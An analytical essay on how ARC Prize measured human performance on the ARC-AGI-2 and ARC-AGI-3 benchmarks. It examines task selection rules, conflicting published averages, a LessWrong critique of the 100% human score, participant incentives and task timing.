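A candidate task remained eligible if at least two people each solved one or more of its test pairs within two attempts. "Attempts" presumably means submitted answers, since the organisers say the limit matches the one for AI systems. About a third of the candidates had more than one test pair, and these could pass even if one person solved only the first pair and another solved only the second.

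Chollet and colleagues also report a final check in which two independent testers completed every task in the three evaluation sets. They cite the chart of panel results for this, so the two testers may be panel members who had already solved the task rather than new people. If "completed" means solving every test pair, the check closes the gap in the first rule.

To make the evaluation sets equally hard, the organisers calculated the share of people who had fully solved each task, then distributed the tasks so that the sets' averages differed by at most one percentage point. The true averages could still be a few points apart, because with about seven results per task and 120 tasks per set, luck alone would typically move a set's average by about one and a half points.

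Luck also affects which tasks pass. In the table below, nine people try each task, and each person has the same chance of solving it. The last column gives the average success rate that the testers would record for the tasks that pass.

| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of nine solve it | Average recorded success rate if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| One in nine (11%) | 26% | 26% |
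| One in five (20%) | 56% | 30% |
| One in three (33%) | 86% | 37% |
| One in two (50%) | 98% | 51% |

A task that only one person in nine can solve still passes the selection about a quarter of the time. When it does, its testers have done unusually well, so the recorded success rate is more than double the true one. A new group of people would probably find such tasks harder than the published averages suggest. This overestimate is small for tasks that half of all people can solve, so its overall size depends on how many very hard tasks passed.

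Selection also guarantees the 100% that ARC Prize reports for the human panel, because the organisers removed every evaluation task that fewer than two people had solved. The 96% for *ARCANA* is a real measurement because it includes the puzzles that too few people solved.

The first version of a LessWrong forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, counts more than 300 candidate tasks on the organisers' chart that fewer than two people had solved. Chollet and colleagues put the total number of candidates at 1,417, which suggests that roughly a fifth of them missed the two-person mark before selection.

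The 100% figure applies to the 360 evaluation tasks. Chollet and colleagues sometimes apply it to all of ARC-AGI-2, but they also write that they did not fully test every public training task on people.

### What the published averages measure

ARC Prize has published at least four averages for human performance on ARC-AGI-2, along with the 100%.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | "Human panel (average)" in the launch announcement, with no calculation given |
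| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate test pairs, including rejected ones |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test pairs after selection, according to the latest technical report |
| 75% | Success rate for each task, averaged over the tasks after selection |
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |

The organisers have described the 66% in three ways. In the May 2025 version of their technical report, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. The January 2026 version describes it as the share of all attempted test pairs that people solved. The first calculation weights every person equally, while the second gives more weight to people who attempted more. The description that accompanies the downloadable tasks, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*,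 gives 66% as average human performance on the public evaluation tasks. The three quantities could be equal by coincidence, but at least one description is probably wrong.

The gap between 66% and 75% could come from how the results are averaged. Suppose ten people try one task and four solve it, while two people try another and both solve it. Six of the 12 attempts succeed, which is 50%. But the success rates for the two tasks are 40% and 100%, which average 70%.

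The selection rule makes this kind of gap likely. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each task. A task that only two people tried could be selected only if both had some success, so tasks with few attempts tend to enter the average with high scores.

Neither figure means that every task has a similar success rate, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the benchmark, states that roughly 75% of participants solve each ARC-AGI-2 task. It also gives 77% as the average worker's score on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, but LeGris and colleagues measured 64.2% on the same set.

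### Where the 60% average came from

The 60% average often quoted for ARC-AGI-2 seems to come from the launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize published it on 24 March 2025, about two months before the human tests ended, so the average cannot include all the results. According to a note under the table, the average is a two-attempt score on the semi-private set.

The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the 66% for the public evaluation set, because the organisers matched the two sets to within a percentage point. It was probably either a preliminary figure that they never updated or one that they calculated differently.

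The same table gives 64.2% as the human average on ARC-AGI-1, which is H-ARC's average after three attempts. After two, it was 60.2%, almost identical to the 60% for ARC-AGI-2. But the ARC-AGI-2 panel had better pay and supervision, and its tasks had already passed a selection test, so the similar averages suggest that the new tasks are harder for people, contrary to ARC Prize's claim that the new version kept "the same relative ease for humans".

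### The LessWrong critique

The LessWrong post argues that the 100% human score on the leaderboard is misleading. ARC Prize listed humans at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes the newer tasks look slightly easier for people. The post takes the 98% to be the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks, whereas no one is known to have scored 100% on an ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

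The 98% may also be a group result. According to the launch announcement, the ARC-AGI-1 panel used the public set, so the 98% can't be the private-set tester's score. The closest match is H-ARC's finding that 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts, although the announcement labels the 98% "at least 2 humans".

The author estimated a fairer human score by reading the number of solvers per task off the organisers' chart. The first version of the post gave an average of about 4.3 solvers for the private set. The organisers had reported nine or ten testers per task, so the average success rate would be at most 48%. A later revision used the semi-private set and gave an average of about 4.8 solvers and a success rate of at most 53%.

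The number of testers per task is the least certain part of this estimate. Dividing the panel's 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 candidate tasks gives 9.5 attempts per task, which may be how the organisers arrived at "nine or ten". But each attempt was at a single test pair, so a person who tried both pairs of a task would count twice. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs gives 7.3 attempts per pair. An average of nine or ten would also be surprising if the number of testers ranged from two to ten.

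The chart counts people who solved test pairs, so 7.3 is probably the better number to compare with the 4.8 solvers. Dividing 4.8 by 7.3 gives an average success rate of 66%, the same as ARC Prize's figure for the public evaluation set. This could be a coincidence, because the evaluation tasks may have had more or fewer testers than the other candidates. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize has since published the human data for ARC-AGI-2. Counting the testers per test pair would resolve this question for the tasks the data covers.

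The objection to the 100% label holds whether the true average is 53% or 66%. ARC Prize adopted the two-person rule to show that people can solve each task under the same two-attempt limit as machines. The rule is a sensible way to test the tasks, but people reading a leaderboard can easily mistake the 100% for an individual's score.

The post also questions whether the pay encouraged people to do their best on hard tasks. With a fixed 90 minutes and $5 per solved task, participants could earn the most by skipping anything that looked slow. They solved a test pair every five or six minutes on average, so someone still stuck after that long would usually have earned more by moving on.

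ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a small group in later tests, with the same $5 bonus, who abandoned difficult tasks to try a larger number of easy ones. The organisers excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentive, though the participants may have understood it correctly.

In the ARC-AGI-2 tests, most people worked through the tasks in order and occasionally went back to one they had failed. The median time was 2.3 minutes for all attempts and 2.2 minutes for successful ones, so a typical failed attempt cannot have lasted much longer than a successful one. Many people apparently gave up fairly soon, and the average scores may understate what they could have done with more time per task.

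The post also raises the concern that some tasks might have several reasonable answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and gives this as a reason for allowing two attempts. If many tasks had three or more equally good answers, even a perfect solver would often miss the expected one. The author thought it more likely that the tasks were just tricky, but predicted in the revised version of the post that no system would ever score above 95%.

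That forecast proved wrong in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private set. It therefore failed at most about five of the 120 tasks because of ambiguity. Unless the model had learned the puzzle designers' preferences from public tasks, most human failures on this set must have come from difficulty, slips or lack of effort.

### How long the tasks took

Chollet and colleagues also give an average completion time of 2.7 minutes per task, which fits the medians of 2.2 and 2.3 minutes if a few people took much longer than the rest. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* put the average at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The report does not explain either figure.

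The five-minute figure is too long to be the average time per attempt. The 515 sessions lasted 46,350 minutes in total, including the survey and tutorial, which works out to 3.5 minutes for each of the 13,405 attempts or 5.6 minutes for each of the 8,277 successes. The organisers may have included time spent on failed attempts in the average time per solution, or they may have measured whole tasks rather than single test pairs.

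The 30-second figure for ARC-AGI-1 is even harder to explain, because H-ARC participants averaged more than four minutes per attempt on the training tasks and more than six on the evaluation tasks. These participants were crowd workers at home and may have taken breaks, but the published data do not support the claim that ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

### The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3

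ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, called environments, that come without instructions. ARC Prize reports testing 458 people, while the technical report lists 486. Participants attended 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, received similar pay to the ARC-AGI-2 panel, and had one try at each environment.

The organisers kept the two-person rule but made it stricter, since a solver now had to complete every level. They returned environments that failed this test to the developers for revision. On the 25 public environments, people succeeded in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one environment beat it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. In the technical report, ARC Prize has described the public environments as easier than the hidden ones, but in its testing policy it has described them as harder than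 the semi-private ones, so it is unclear how far the 42% applies to the rest.

A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs to finish compared with a human baseline. The scoring formula squares the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median because a lucky early choice could let one player finish in so few actions that others could not match the result, however well they reasoned.

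This median covers only the testers who finished the level. If five of ten testers finish, the baseline is the third-best performance out of ten. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 criticises this choice and the lack of an average score for all testers. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a special test setup. A score of 100% means roughly matching the median successful player, which most people who tried the public environments did not do.
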